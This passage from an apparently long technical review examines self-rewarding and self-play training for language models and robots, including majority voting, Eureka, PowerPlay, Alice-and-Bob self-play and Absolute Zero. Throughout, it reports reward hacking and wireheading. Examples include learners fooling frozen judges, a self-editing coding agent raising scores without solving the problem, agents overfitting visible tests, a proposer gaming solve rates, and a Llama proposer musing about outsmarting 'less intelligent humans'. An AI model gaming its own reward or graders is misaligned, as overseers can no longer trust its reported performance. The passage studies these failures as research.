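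Errors with a common cause behave differently from random ones. When Wilson and colleagues flipped about 20% of the rewards according to response length, the update only weakly resembled the correct one (a cosine of 0.29, where 1 means the same direction). At 31%, it pointed slightly the wrong way. In all five models they measured, real majority-vote errors looked like random ones.

This is the best argument for voting, since it explains how a model can learn from labels that are often wrong. The majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard problems that the model had not trained on. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. But training on the real answers still worked better, raising majority-vote accuracy on a standard test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for voting.

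Wilson and colleagues' runs were also short, at 20 steps of 256 problems, or about 5,000 in total. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after about 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The models and settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but Wilson and colleagues' measurements probably describe the rise in performance better than the later fall.

### Why the errors start to agree

Collapse depends on how many problems the model trains on. He et al. trained models for the same number of steps on problem sets of different sizes. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else.

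Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism. Take a set of yes/no problems, and let *p* be the chance that the model answers yes to one of them. With three votes per problem, the average push towards yes is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose the model says yes 60% of the time on half the problems and 40% on the rest. The pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel in any parameter that all the problems share. Now suppose chance tilts the model slightly towards yes, to 65% and 45%. The pushes become +0.068 and −0.025, which no longer cancel, so the tilt grows. If the model had started at 90% and 10%, a similar tilt to 92% and 12% would give pushes of +0.062 and −0.080, and the tilt would shrink.

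A shared bias grows while the model is undecided and shrinks once it is confident. With N problems, each gets only 1/N of the training that would make the model confident about it, while the shared parameters learn from all N. A larger set therefore keeps the model undecided for longer and gives the bias more time to take over. This would explain why easy problems and confident starting models are safer. It also reconciles the collapse with Wilson and colleagues' result, because errors that cancel early on can line up later.

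In Ding's simulations, stability gave way to collapse at about 536 problems under one setting. This is close to He and colleagues' threshold only by coincidence, because Ding chose how strongly the problems were coupled. A better test used a small neural network whose task was to determine whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. The network never collapsed when Ding changed its output so that nothing could push every answer the same way, but it did collapse when he put a shared push back in.

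The theory was worse at predicting which networks would fail. Forecasts made before training were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. Rewarding the network for an even mix of yes and no stopped it from always giving the same answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task. Checking for a repeated answer like "1" would miss this kind of collapse.

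### Producing an answer and checking one

Voting improves a model only while the vote is more accurate than a single attempt. Shafayat and colleagues define this difference as a generation–verification gap. The gap closes as the attempts come to agree, because a unanimous vote is exactly as accurate as any one of them. It lasts longer in some tasks, such as the puzzle Countdown, where the player must combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, finding 7 × 3 − 2 takes some search, but checking it takes only a moment.

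In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used this gap by having a frozen copy of Qwen 2.5 7B judge the answers of a second copy as it trained. They tried four sets of instructions for the judge. Under the three less explicit sets, the judge rejected wrong answers well at first, but the learner then found answers that fooled it, and true performance suffered. Under the most explicit set, the judge stayed reliable and the learner improved by about 20%, the same as when a program checked the arithmetic.

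The judge doesn't have to be perfect. On simple integration problems it made about 10% errors in each direction, and the learner still improved. On harder problems from a university integration contest, the learner levelled off at 43%, which was an 8% improvement by the researchers' count. They think the frozen judge had become the limit. A judge can also teach a model that is better at the task than the judge is. The researchers used GPT-4o, which scores 42% on the contest, to judge a model that started at 50%. That model reached 67% and was still improving when they stopped because of cost.

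He and colleagues also got good results when a model checked its own Countdown answers. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model started to exploit them, but then recovered, and true performance kept rising. The researchers class this reward as external, along with compilers and proof checkers. That definition of "external" seems too broad, since the model still judges its own answers. Countdown answers are easy to judge correctly, which may not be true of essays or research plans.

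### Is it wireheading?

Under majority voting, no single attempt can set its own reward, because it earns reward only if other attempts agree. Africa and Ting's proof assumes an action that always earns the maximum reward, which an individual answer doesn't. But a whole policy can meet that condition. A model that answers "1" to every problem always gets full reward, just as it would from a reward program consisting of `return 1`.

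The final collapse is wireheading under the broad definition, which covers any control over how reward is measured, because the model's answers produce the label and the model has made that label independent of the question. The early stages only resemble wireheading, since reward still depends on what the model can work out about the problem. Confidence rewards are closer to wireheading from the start, because a model can raise them directly by writing more predictable text.

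If the labels come from the starting model and stay fixed during training, answering "1" earns reward only where the label is 1. The trained model can still learn the labels' mistakes, which is ordinary reward hacking, but it can't change the labels. A frozen judge gives similar protection, though the model may still learn to fool it.

It is less clear how much this protection weakens training. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels worked about as well as fresh ones. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels provided far less of the useful update than fresh ones, despite being nearly as accurate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes other safeguards, such as intervening when right answers start to disappear from the votes, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *JURY-RL* removes that dependence by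 using the vote only to nominate an answer, which a proof checker then accepts or rejects.

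## Can the agent write rewards if something else decides which ones to keep?

Designers can let the agent write or adapt its own reward programs and use a standard the agent did not write to decide which ones to keep. *JURY-RL* similarly divides the choice of an answer between votes and a proof checker. An agent that invents new goals needs an outside standard anyway, because a reward program's own output can't show whether the program is any good.

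### Two nested searches

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) borrows this arrangement from evolution. An animal is born with certain rewards, such as the taste of food, and spends its life learning how to get them. Natural selection favours rewards that lead animals to leave more offspring.

In the formal version, a fitness function F scores everything an agent does in its lifetime. The best reward function R\* is the one whose learners achieve the highest fitness on average:

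R\* = argmax_R E[F(h_R)]

Here h_R is the history of an agent that learns from R, and the average runs over the environments the agent might find itself in. The formula hides a second maximisation, because the agent is trying to maximise R while it learns. If the learner is good enough to find the best policy, the two searches are:

- inner: π_R = argmax_π J(π, R)
- outer: R\* = argmax_R F(π_R)

Suppose F counts how many of the three toys the tidying robot puts away:

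| Reward program | Return under that program | What the robot learns | Toys put away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `return 1` | 10 | nothing | 0 |
| The tidy-room test | 6 | to tidy | 3 |

The outer search ignores returns and compares only the last column, so it picks the tidy-room test. But if F were the robot's own reward, the two searches would be the same and would pick `return 1`.

Using F as the reward can work worse than searching for one. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, an agent lives in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness at each step when it isn't hungry. Water adds no fitness, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. But some reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent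 kept drinking and didn't eat often enough. The outer search rejected those reward functions because fitness was low, even though the agents were doing what their rewards encouraged.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case where the best reward function encourages behaviour with no immediate use. Food appears in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions favours opening boxes from the start, so the agent plays with empty boxes and already knows how to open them when the food arrives. The agent therefore doesn't have to want what the outer standard measures, which leaves room for curiosity.

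### Eureka and its successors

These reward functions were short lists of numbers, so the researchers could try a coarse grid of them. When reward functions are programs, there are too many to try them all, but a language model narrows the search by writing plausible ones.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the best-known system of this kind, adapting Singh's definition to reward functions written as code. It works like this:

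1. GPT-4 reads the source code of a robot simulator, with any reward code removed, and a short description of the task. It writes 16 reward programs.
2. A separate policy trains on each program that runs.
3. A fitness function F, which people had supplied with the task, scores the trained policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best program, its score and a log of how each part of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 more programs.

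GPT-4 writes 400 programs per task, over five runs of five rounds each. Across 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83%, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

F was used both to select the rewards and to measure the final results. The researchers trained five fresh policies on each winning reward, so the gains are unlikely to come from one lucky training run. But a reward that exploited a flaw in F would have scored well both times, so the figures can't show how often rewards did this.

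Many later systems improve the search and keep the outside measure. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidate programs in a tree and prompts the language model for changes that raise the task score. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robot navigation using several given metrics. *R2E* (2026) keeps a pool of the best rewards and leaves open how to decide when the search should stop. The stopping point affects safety as well as compute, since a longer search has more chances to find a flaw in F.

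In all of these, the language model reads the results but doesn't train on them. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, trained the reward writer too. A small language model writes a formula φ, an inner policy θ trains on the resulting reward R_φ, and the writer's own reward is the policy's success rate on validation tasks kept out of its training:

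- the policy maximises E[R_φ(output)]
- the writer maximises E[success of θ\*(φ) on validation tasks]

This setup is Singh's pair of searches with a learner at both levels. A reward function that always gave the same reward would not train the policy, so the learner that wrote it would gain little.

The writer can only combine blocks of code that people wrote. For mathematics, these check whether the final answer is right, whether it is in a box, whether phrases like "Step 1" appear, and whether the right answer appears anywhere in the output. A policy could exploit the last check by listing dozens of numbers, but that would not help the writer, because validation checks only the final answer.

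On school mathematics problems, the average score of policies trained on the writer's formulas rose from 75.1% at the start of the search to 78.3% at the end. When GPT-4o wrote the formulas without being trained, the average stayed between 76.2% and 77.0%. The researchers also reversed the formatting check so that it penalised correct formatting, and the writer learned to give it a negative weight. So the outer level can correct a faulty component without anyone pointing out the fault.

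Training the writer also increases the risk that it will game the validation measure, because training shifts its parameters towards whatever raises that measure. Cheng and colleagues found no sign of gaming, as scores on separate test tasks rose along with validation scores. But their measure was unusually hard to game, because it compared answers with known ones or used the simulator's record of success.

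### Dropping the human measure

For many tasks, nobody has a good F. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tried to do without one in a racing game. The instruction was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, which is hard to express as a number. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, five of which were used to train drivers. A second model compared the drivers in pairs, using video and driving data, and picked the best. One of the researchers then watched that driver and wrote feedback for the next round.

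All ten runs with this feedback produced a driver that stayed within limits on collisions and time off the track. When a language model wrote the feedback instead, only three of ten did. The model that picked winners agreed with human judges 74% of the time, compared with 79% agreement among the humans. It picked the winners in both conditions, so the difference came from the feedback. Feedback probably matters because pairwise comparison always produces a winner, even if all five drivers cut corners, so someone still has to notice when the best one is unacceptable.

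Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, removed people from the loop altogether. Their system, LEARN-Opt, reads a description of the robot and its task. It then writes three programs that measure performance, which vote on the best reward function. The researchers compared it with Eureka and with a version of LEARN-Opt that used human-written metrics, running each system ten times. Each cell below gives the average run, then the best:

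| Task (higher is better) | Original reward | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with human metrics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged "ant", forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55, 7.82 | 5.30, 8.07 | 7.01, 7.49 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99, 5.90 | 4.46, 5.42 | 4.53, 5.14 |
| Robot arm, share of time with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07, 0.26 | 0.15, 0.52 | 0.16, 0.54 |

The best LEARN-Opt runs match or beat Eureka's on two of these tasks, although Eureka had the human metrics. But the average run is worse than the original reward, so a user would have to run the system several times and pick a good result. Cardenoso and Caarls identified the best runs with the human metrics that LEARN-Opt was meant to replace, and a user without those metrics couldn't be sure of picking the same runs.

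The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that reward hacking is harder to deal with when no human specified the objective. In LEARN-Opt, the model may write a poor measure, but it has no incentive to write a lenient one because it isn't trained on the scores. If it were, it could benefit from writing measures that gave every candidate the top score, and the outer level would be no safer than the inner one.

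### Goals written as code

Eureka is given its task, whereas an autotelic agent also has to choose its tasks. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* (2024), Pourcel and colleagues have a language model write new goals directly as code for reward functions, considering how difficult and learnable the goals seem. A single policy then trains on them. In preliminary experiments, more of the goals were learnable than with an adapted version of *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), in which language models write both the reward function and the simulated environment. According to Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, OMNI-EPIC generated more than 200 tasks, including clearing dishes from tables in a crowded restaurant, before its developers stopped it because of the computing cost.

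Designers can't write a separate F for a goal that nobody has thought of. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) is among the work that sets this problem aside. It assumes that some mechanism has already produced the goals and their reward functions, and studies how to learn them efficiently. Designers who don't make this assumption need a standard that applies to any goal, and the most common one is whether the agent is getting better at the goal.

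### Learning progress and the noisy television

An older idea was to reward surprise, measured as the agent's error *e* in predicting what it will see next. This encourages exploration, but an agent rewarded for surprise may settle in front of a television showing random static, because it can never learn to predict the next picture. Learning progress rewards the fall in error instead:

- surprise: r_t = e_t
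- learning progress: r_t = e_(t−k) − e_t

If the error on static stays at 0.9, surprise pays 0.9 at every step and learning progress pays nothing.

The same idea works for goals, with success rates in place of prediction errors. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI*, test the agent regularly and keep two running averages of its success on each goal. One follows recent results closely and the other changes more slowly. Learning progress is the gap between them, after an adjustment that gives more weight to goals with low success rates. Leaving out the adjustment, four goals for the robot might look like this:

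| Goal | Recent success | Slower average | Learning progress | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Have the basket where it already is | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lift the house | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Collect the toys | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Regret, another common standard, is the best result so far minus the average result. It doesn't distinguish the coin toss from the toys, and neither does a learnability reward based only on the current solve rate. Learning progress ranks the toys above the coin toss. It is also zero for a goal whose reward program is `return 1`, since the robot succeeds every time and never improves.

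Measuring progress on a goal takes many attempts, and an agent may have thousands of goals. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) has the agent's language model predict its success from the wording of a goal, so that progress on one goal informs its estimates for similar ones. Carta and colleagues train a similar predictor on recent successes and failures. An agent could deceive itself with such a predictor for a while, but real attempts would correct the predictions, provided that the verdicts on those attempts are accurate.

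That condition fails if the agent writes the verdicts, because its reward programs can then report steady progress whatever the robot does. Noise is a milder problem. If the robot guesses coin tosses in two batches of 20, its success rates will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, which looks like progress unless the averages smooth it out.

Zhang and colleagues use the absolute size of the gap, so that the agent returns to skills it is losing. This does no harm when learning progress only determines which goals to practise, but if it were the reward, an agent would be rewarded for forgetting a skill and again for relearning it. Signed changes prevent this because they telescope, like the rewards for Metoyer's needs, so an agent can get at most 1 in total from each goal. But it can still keep collecting reward by inventing slightly different goals, such as putting the same toy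 in the basket from one centimetre further away each time.

### Is the goal interesting?

Zhang and colleagues wanted to filter out such variations. They set up a Minecraft-like game with 15 tasks they considered interesting, 90 boring variations such as collecting a different number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks the agent could never complete. They told a language model which tasks the agent could already do, and the model predicted which others people would find interesting. The system multiplied the sampling weight of boring tasks by 0.001.

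If the agent were making equal progress on all 105 learnable tasks, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would give the interesting ones 14% of the practice. Adding the filter, with perfect labels, would raise this to over 99%. In the experiments, agents trained with learning progress and the filter did better than agents trained with learning progress alone.

The researchers turned to a language model because agents tend to exploit handwritten formulas for novelty, for instance by producing solutions that differ only superficially. But a system could also learn to exploit a model's judgement. OMNI-EPIC stores each task as a description and a program. If its task writer trained on the judge's approval, it could learn to describe a rescue mission while writing a program that rewards standing still. The judge would notice only if it compared the code with the description. In practice the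 language models are frozen, which removes the incentive. Freezing them also limits what they can invent, as the computer scientist Jakob Foerster told Science News.

### Keeping the main reward, or a user's purpose

Richard Sutton and colleagues proposed a narrower kind of freedom. Their agent sets itself "reward-respecting" subtasks, which keep the main reward and add a bonus for stopping in a state with some chosen feature. For a subtask that ends after *k* steps, the agent maximises

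r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)·r_k + γ^k·(V(s_k) + b·x(s_k))

where the r's are main rewards, V estimates the main reward still to come, x says how strongly the feature is present, and b is the size of the bonus.

Suppose the robot gives itself the subtask of reaching the basket, and it loses 5 points of main reward if it breaks a vase. If the subtask rewarded only reaching the basket, the robot might drive straight through the vase. With a reward-respecting subtask and a bonus of 2, it goes round. If the robot sets x to 1 everywhere, it gets the bonus wherever it stops, but it still loses 5 points if it breaks the vase. A bonus of 20 would outweigh that loss, so someone has to limit b. The method also needs a main reward from outside, and it protects the agent only against harms that the main reward penalizes.

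*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) uses a person's spoken instruction, such as "Learn to manipulate blue objects", to narrow what a robot explores. A language model picks out the relevant objects, and a simulated robot arm starts each session near one of them. The arm's exploration reward has three equally weighted parts: novelty, being within 15 cm of the object, and having lifted it at least 5 cm.

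The robot could collect the last two rewards indefinitely by holding a cube in the air. The experiments suggest that it did more than this, since it also learned to push cubes and put them in boxes, which the added rewards did not directly encourage. It did better than two less focused systems on tasks with the chosen cube, and somewhat worse on other tasks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because most of the results come from three training runs per condition. The robot also had little scope to wirehead, because people had written the rules for proximity and lifting, although the language model chose the objects.

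### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) uses tests in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. It is a coding agent, built on a frozen language model, that edits its own tools and working methods. Each new version attempts programming tasks, and the system archives the versions that still work and picks from the archive which ones to modify next. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, its success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

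The agent rewrites itself rather than a reward program, but the defence is the same, since tests it didn't write determine which versions do well. Its designers report that it sometimes raised its score on a measure without solving the problem the measure was meant to detect.

Other self-improving code agents can often raise their test scores without really improving their code. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly optimised code against visible tests while the researchers held back other tasks. The share of optimisations that improved the visible score but not the results on the held-back tasks was 73.8% on a benchmark of code for graphics processors and 46.8% on one of algorithms. Some of these agents may have fitted the visible tests by accident, but selection on those tests would still have favoured their code. Held-back tasks expose the problem only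 if designers don't use them to choose between versions. Otherwise, the search can start to fit them too.

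## How can a model set its own tasks without setting its own score?

Comparing reward programs by an outside test takes a lot of compute, because an agent has to train on each program before the test can rank it. Self-play takes less when the model sets its own problems and an outside verifier, such as a Python interpreter, checks the answers. The model can't get a wrong answer marked right, but the designer still has to give it an incentive to choose problems worth solving.

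### PowerPlay

An early design left even the success test to the machine. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, described a program that searches for pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to its own problem solver. It accepts a pair only if it can show that:

1. the old solver fails the new task;
2. the changed solver succeeds at it;
3. the changed solver can still do every earlier task.

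PowerPlay writes its own reward programs, because each task includes its own test of success. But it can't add a task that the old solver already passes. This rules out `return 1`, and it rules out "the basket is in the corner" when the basket is already there. The new solver must also still solve every earlier task, which stops the system from forgetting a skill, relearning it and counting it as new.

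A task can meet these conditions without being worth doing. "Raise the arm to 41 degrees when shown the number 12" would qualify, and so would 42 degrees for the number 13. Schmidhuber argues that the system can't keep inventing such trivial tasks forever by setting aside fresh memory for each one, because memory runs out and the solver then has to reuse code across tasks. Once it has a general rule for angles, it already passes the next test in the series, so that test no longer counts as new. He also advised against letting a general version run uncontrolled on the internet, because its self-set tasks might conflict with what people want.

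### Alice and Bob

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, made the task-setter demonstrate each task. Two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling the same agent. Alice acts for a while and then stops. In one version Bob has to undo what she did. In the other, the environment resets and he has to reach the state she reached. Leaving out a scaling constant, the rewards are

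- Bob: −t_B
- Alice: max(0, t_B − t_A)

where t_A and t_B are the number of steps each of them took. If Bob fails, t_B counts as whatever Alice left of the time limit. With a limit of 30 steps, Alice's reward works out like this:

| Alice's steps | Bob's result | Alice's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | succeeds in 5 | 0 |
| 5 | fails, so t_B = 25 | 20 |
| 12 | fails, so t_B = 18 | 6 |

Alice therefore does best with the shortest task that Bob can't do, which is likely to be just beyond his current ability. As he improves, she has to find something harder. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in small, predictable environments, the game reaches equilibrium only when Bob knows the fastest route between any two states, and by then Alice gets no reward.

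In the repeat version every task is possible, because Alice has just done it. The undo version needs an environment where actions are more or less reversible. Otherwise Alice could break a vase in one step and collect a high reward every time. Neither player judges whether Bob succeeded, since that depends only on the state he reaches.

### Three puzzles from one program

Alice can only set tasks she can carry out herself. A language model that writes programs doesn't have this limit, because a computer can run a program whose result the model couldn't predict. The system in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) relies on this. One language model both proposes and solves the tasks, under different instructions, and is trained in both roles.

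Every task comes from a program *p*, an input *i* and the output *o* = *p*(*i*). Here is a program from one of their examples, slightly shortened:

```python
def f(numbers):
    new = {0: 2, 1: 3, 2: 1, 3: 0, 4: 4}
    return sum(new[n] for n in numbers)
```

It swaps each digit for another and adds up the results, so [1, 2, 3] becomes 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. Hiding a different part of the triplet gives a different kind of task:

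| Task | The solver sees | The solver gives | Python accepts it if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | the program and [1, 2, 3] | an output | it equals 4 |
| Abduction | the program and 4 | an input | the program turns it into 4 |
| Induction | some input–output pairs and a hint | a program | it also gets the hidden pairs right |

An abduction task can have many right answers. Here [4] and [0, 0] are as good as [1, 2, 3].

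For deduction and abduction, the proposer sees six earlier tasks, is told to write something different, and then writes a program and an input. For induction, it gets an existing program and writes more inputs for it, along with a message to help the solver. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied to start the loop was a program that returns its input unchanged.

The proposer never supplies the official output. When it wrote ten inputs for the program above, it also worked out the ten outputs in its reasoning. It got them all right, but the system ran the program anyway and stored what Python returned.

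### What the checks block

A proposal has to pass three checks before it becomes a task.

The first check is for syntax. Python runs the program on the proposed input, and the program must return something without raising an error. This blocks broken code and questions that have no answer.

The second protects the computer that runs the training by rejecting any program that uses a banned module, such as `subprocess`, which can start other programs. The banned modules also include `random`, `time` and `datetime`, which are obvious ways to make a program behave differently from one run to the next.

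The third check is for determinism. Python runs the program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. Zhao and colleagues added this check to keep answer-checking simple, but it also blocks one way of getting unearned reward. A program that returned 0 or 1 at random would hold the solver's success rate at about half, however good the solver became. Two runs would catch this program only half the time, because their outputs would match the other half. A program that changed its answer once in a hundred runs would pass about 98% of the time. The check therefore relies on the banned list to exclude many random programs.

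### The learnability reward

A program can pass every check and still be a poor exercise. To estimate how useful a task is, the model attempts it 8 times in the solver role. If *s* is the solve rate, the proposer's reward is

- 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1
- 1 − *s* otherwise

With 2 successes in 8 attempts, *s* is 0.25 and the proposer gets 0.75.

| Successes out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
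| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |

This seems to favour tasks that the solver almost never gets right, but those tasks often produce no success in 8 attempts and then pay nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the proposer can expect

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸

The proposer's expected reward is only 0.07 when the solver's chance of success, *p*, is 1%. It peaks at 0.65 when *p* is about 26%, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four.

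The exact shape of the reward may not matter much. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) moved the reward's peak to tasks with a solve rate of one half, on the theory that these are the most informative. Final accuracy fell by 2%.

### One task through the loop

Suppose the proposer submits the digit-swapping program as a deduction task, with a list of 40 digits as the input.

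1. Python runs the program, which returns 83 without an error.
2. The program uses no banned module.
3. Python runs it again and gets 83 again. The system stores the program, the list and the number 83 in a buffer of valid tasks.
4. The model sees the program and the list, and answers 8 times. Two of its answers are 83, so the proposer's reward is 0.75.
5. The model also answers in the solver role for training. It gets 1 for answering 83, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a badly formatted one.
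6. Training compares each reward with the average for the same role and the same type of task, and divides the difference by the spread. If deduction proposals averaged 0.4 with a spread of 0.35, this one scores (0.75 − 0.4)/0.35 = +1, and the model becomes more likely to propose tasks like it.

Suppose the proposer submits the program `return 1`. It passes every check because it runs, does no harm and always gives the same output. The solver answers 1 all eight times, so the solve rate is 1 and the proposer gets 0. The proposer does no better by submitting it as an abduction task, because every valid input produces 1. In the batch above, a reward of 0 gives a score of (0 − 0.4)/0.35 = −1.1, which makes such proposals less likely. The tidying robot earned the maximum reward because `return 1` was its grader. Here the program is only the question, and the grader correctly marks 1 as the answer.

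A reward of 0 doesn't always discourage trivial tasks, though. Invalid proposals score below 0, so if most of a batch were invalid, a trivial task would score above average and training would encourage more like it. That should stop once the model can write valid code reliably. Trivial tasks also stay in the buffer, because the system stores every valid task whatever reward it earned. They can reappear as examples for the proposer or as practice for the solver.

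The system also has to keep the two roles' rewards apart. Consider what the model earns in both roles together, assuming that its wrong answers are well formatted:

| Task | Proposer | Solver, on average | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved 2 times in 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125 | 0.625 |
| `return 1` | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If a model planned its proposing and solving together to maximise total reward, it would set itself trivial tasks. Training doesn't encourage this, because each proposal is credited only with the proposer's reward. The protection therefore depends on both Python and how the designers assign credit.

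### What a solve rate can't show

A solve rate measures difficulty, and a task can be difficult without teaching the model anything new. Zhao and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked a model for programs that built on earlier ones. Given an old program *g*, the model was supposed to write a new program *f* that did something further with *g*'s result, but *f* often just returned that result unchanged. Such a copy is as hard as the original, so if the solver got the original right 2 times in 8, the copy should also earn a reward of 0.75. The researchers dropped the idea, though they suggested that a stricter version could run the code and penalise such copies.

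They also noticed that some programs gave away the answer through comments or variables defined outside the main function. The proposer has little reason to give away too much, because its reward falls as the solver succeeds more often. But a partial hint might turn a hopeless task into one the solver sometimes gets right. Removing the comments lowered performance significantly, and removing the variables lowered it noticeably, so the final system kept both.

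*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), which describes a model that plants bugs in software and then tries to fix them, argues that self-play of this kind need not lead to steady improvement. A chess player can keep winning only by playing well, but a proposer only has to keep the solve rate near the value that earns the most reward. A capable enough proposer may be able to do that without the solver learning anything useful.

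One way is to make success a matter of luck. The paper's example is a test that passes or fails according to a scrambled number computed from the solver's own code. The test is deterministic, but a solver that can't follow the scrambling can only guess. Absolute Zero doesn't let the proposer write a test like this, but an abduction task comes close, because Python checks the solver's input by running the proposer's program on it. If the program scrambled its input in a way the solver couldn't follow and returned a number from 0 to 3, a guess would be right about a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the success rate that gives the proposer the highest reward. The banned list includes `hashlib`, a standard tool for this kind of scrambling, but a model could write its own, though Zhao and colleagues report no case of this.

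The other way, which the paper says applies to Absolute Zero too, is "tunnel vision", in which the proposer finds one setting that controls difficulty and keeps turning it up. With the digit-swapping program, it could use 40 digits today and 60 next week. The solver would get better only at adding long lists, while the proposer kept earning nearly its best reward. The paper recommends basing tasks on large and varied real-world data, and stopping self-play before the proposer gets this far.

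In the runs that Zhao and colleagues report, the proposed programs became more varied and more complex as training went on, although the reward formula has no term for either. Chae and colleagues likewise found that the questions got harder during training. Neither result rules out tunnel vision in longer runs or with stronger models.

### The results

The table gives average scores on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, before and after training. The overall figure is the average of the coding and mathematics averages.

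| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 3.2 |

The two 7B models gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had practised only on Python puzzles. Comparable models trained on human-written coding problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. The 7B coding model's overall score was 50.4, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its kind, and those earlier models had trained on thousands of problems selected by people. Within the coding family, larger models gained more.

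These gains show that the puzzles were good practice and that the marks were honest. They say less about the proposer's reward, because the system worked nearly as well without it. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer's role untrained, the plain 7B model's overall score was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the comparison with the 7B coding model and a slightly different set of benchmarks:

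| | Coding | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver trained only (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Both roles trained (average of three runs) | 56.9 | 47.7 |

Training the proposer helped a little with coding and not at all with mathematics. *CompassPlay* attributes this weakness to the solve rate, since two tasks of equal difficulty can teach different things. The paper's reward favours tasks that would change the solver's parameters in the same direction as a set of 32 mathematics problems with known solutions. This improved mathematics scores by 2.7 points over Absolute Zero's reward, but it again relies on problems chosen by people.

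It is also unclear how much the solver learned that was new. Chae and colleagues counted the problems each model solved at least once within a set number of attempts. The trained models solved more than the original models when given few attempts but fewer when given many, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally.

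Zhao and colleagues also report what they call an "uh-oh moment". While inventing a task, the Llama model wrote that it wanted a ludicrously convoluted function and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several worrying passages from this model and conclude that such systems still need oversight.

The passage is weak evidence of hostility. The proposer's instructions are to devise a demanding "I.Q. test" for a test subject, and it is rewarded for tasks that the solver usually fails, so trying to outsmart the solver is close to its assigned task. The remark about humans is not part of that task, but nothing in the system would have discouraged it, because the reward depends on whether the program is valid and how often the solver succeeds, regardless of how alarming the proposer's reasoning is.

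### What people fixed and what the model chose

Absolute Zero advertises "zero data", which is true of the training problems. People still made most of the decisions that determine the score:

| People fixed | The model chose |
| --- | --- |
| the Python interpreter and the rule for comparing answers | the programs |
| the three types of task | the inputs |
| the checks and the banned modules | the messages that accompany induction tasks |
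| both reward formulas, and which role gets credit for what | how hard to make each task |
| the instructions for each role | how to solve it |

The starting models had also learned from large amounts of human-written text and code, which is presumably why they could write sensible programs from the first step.

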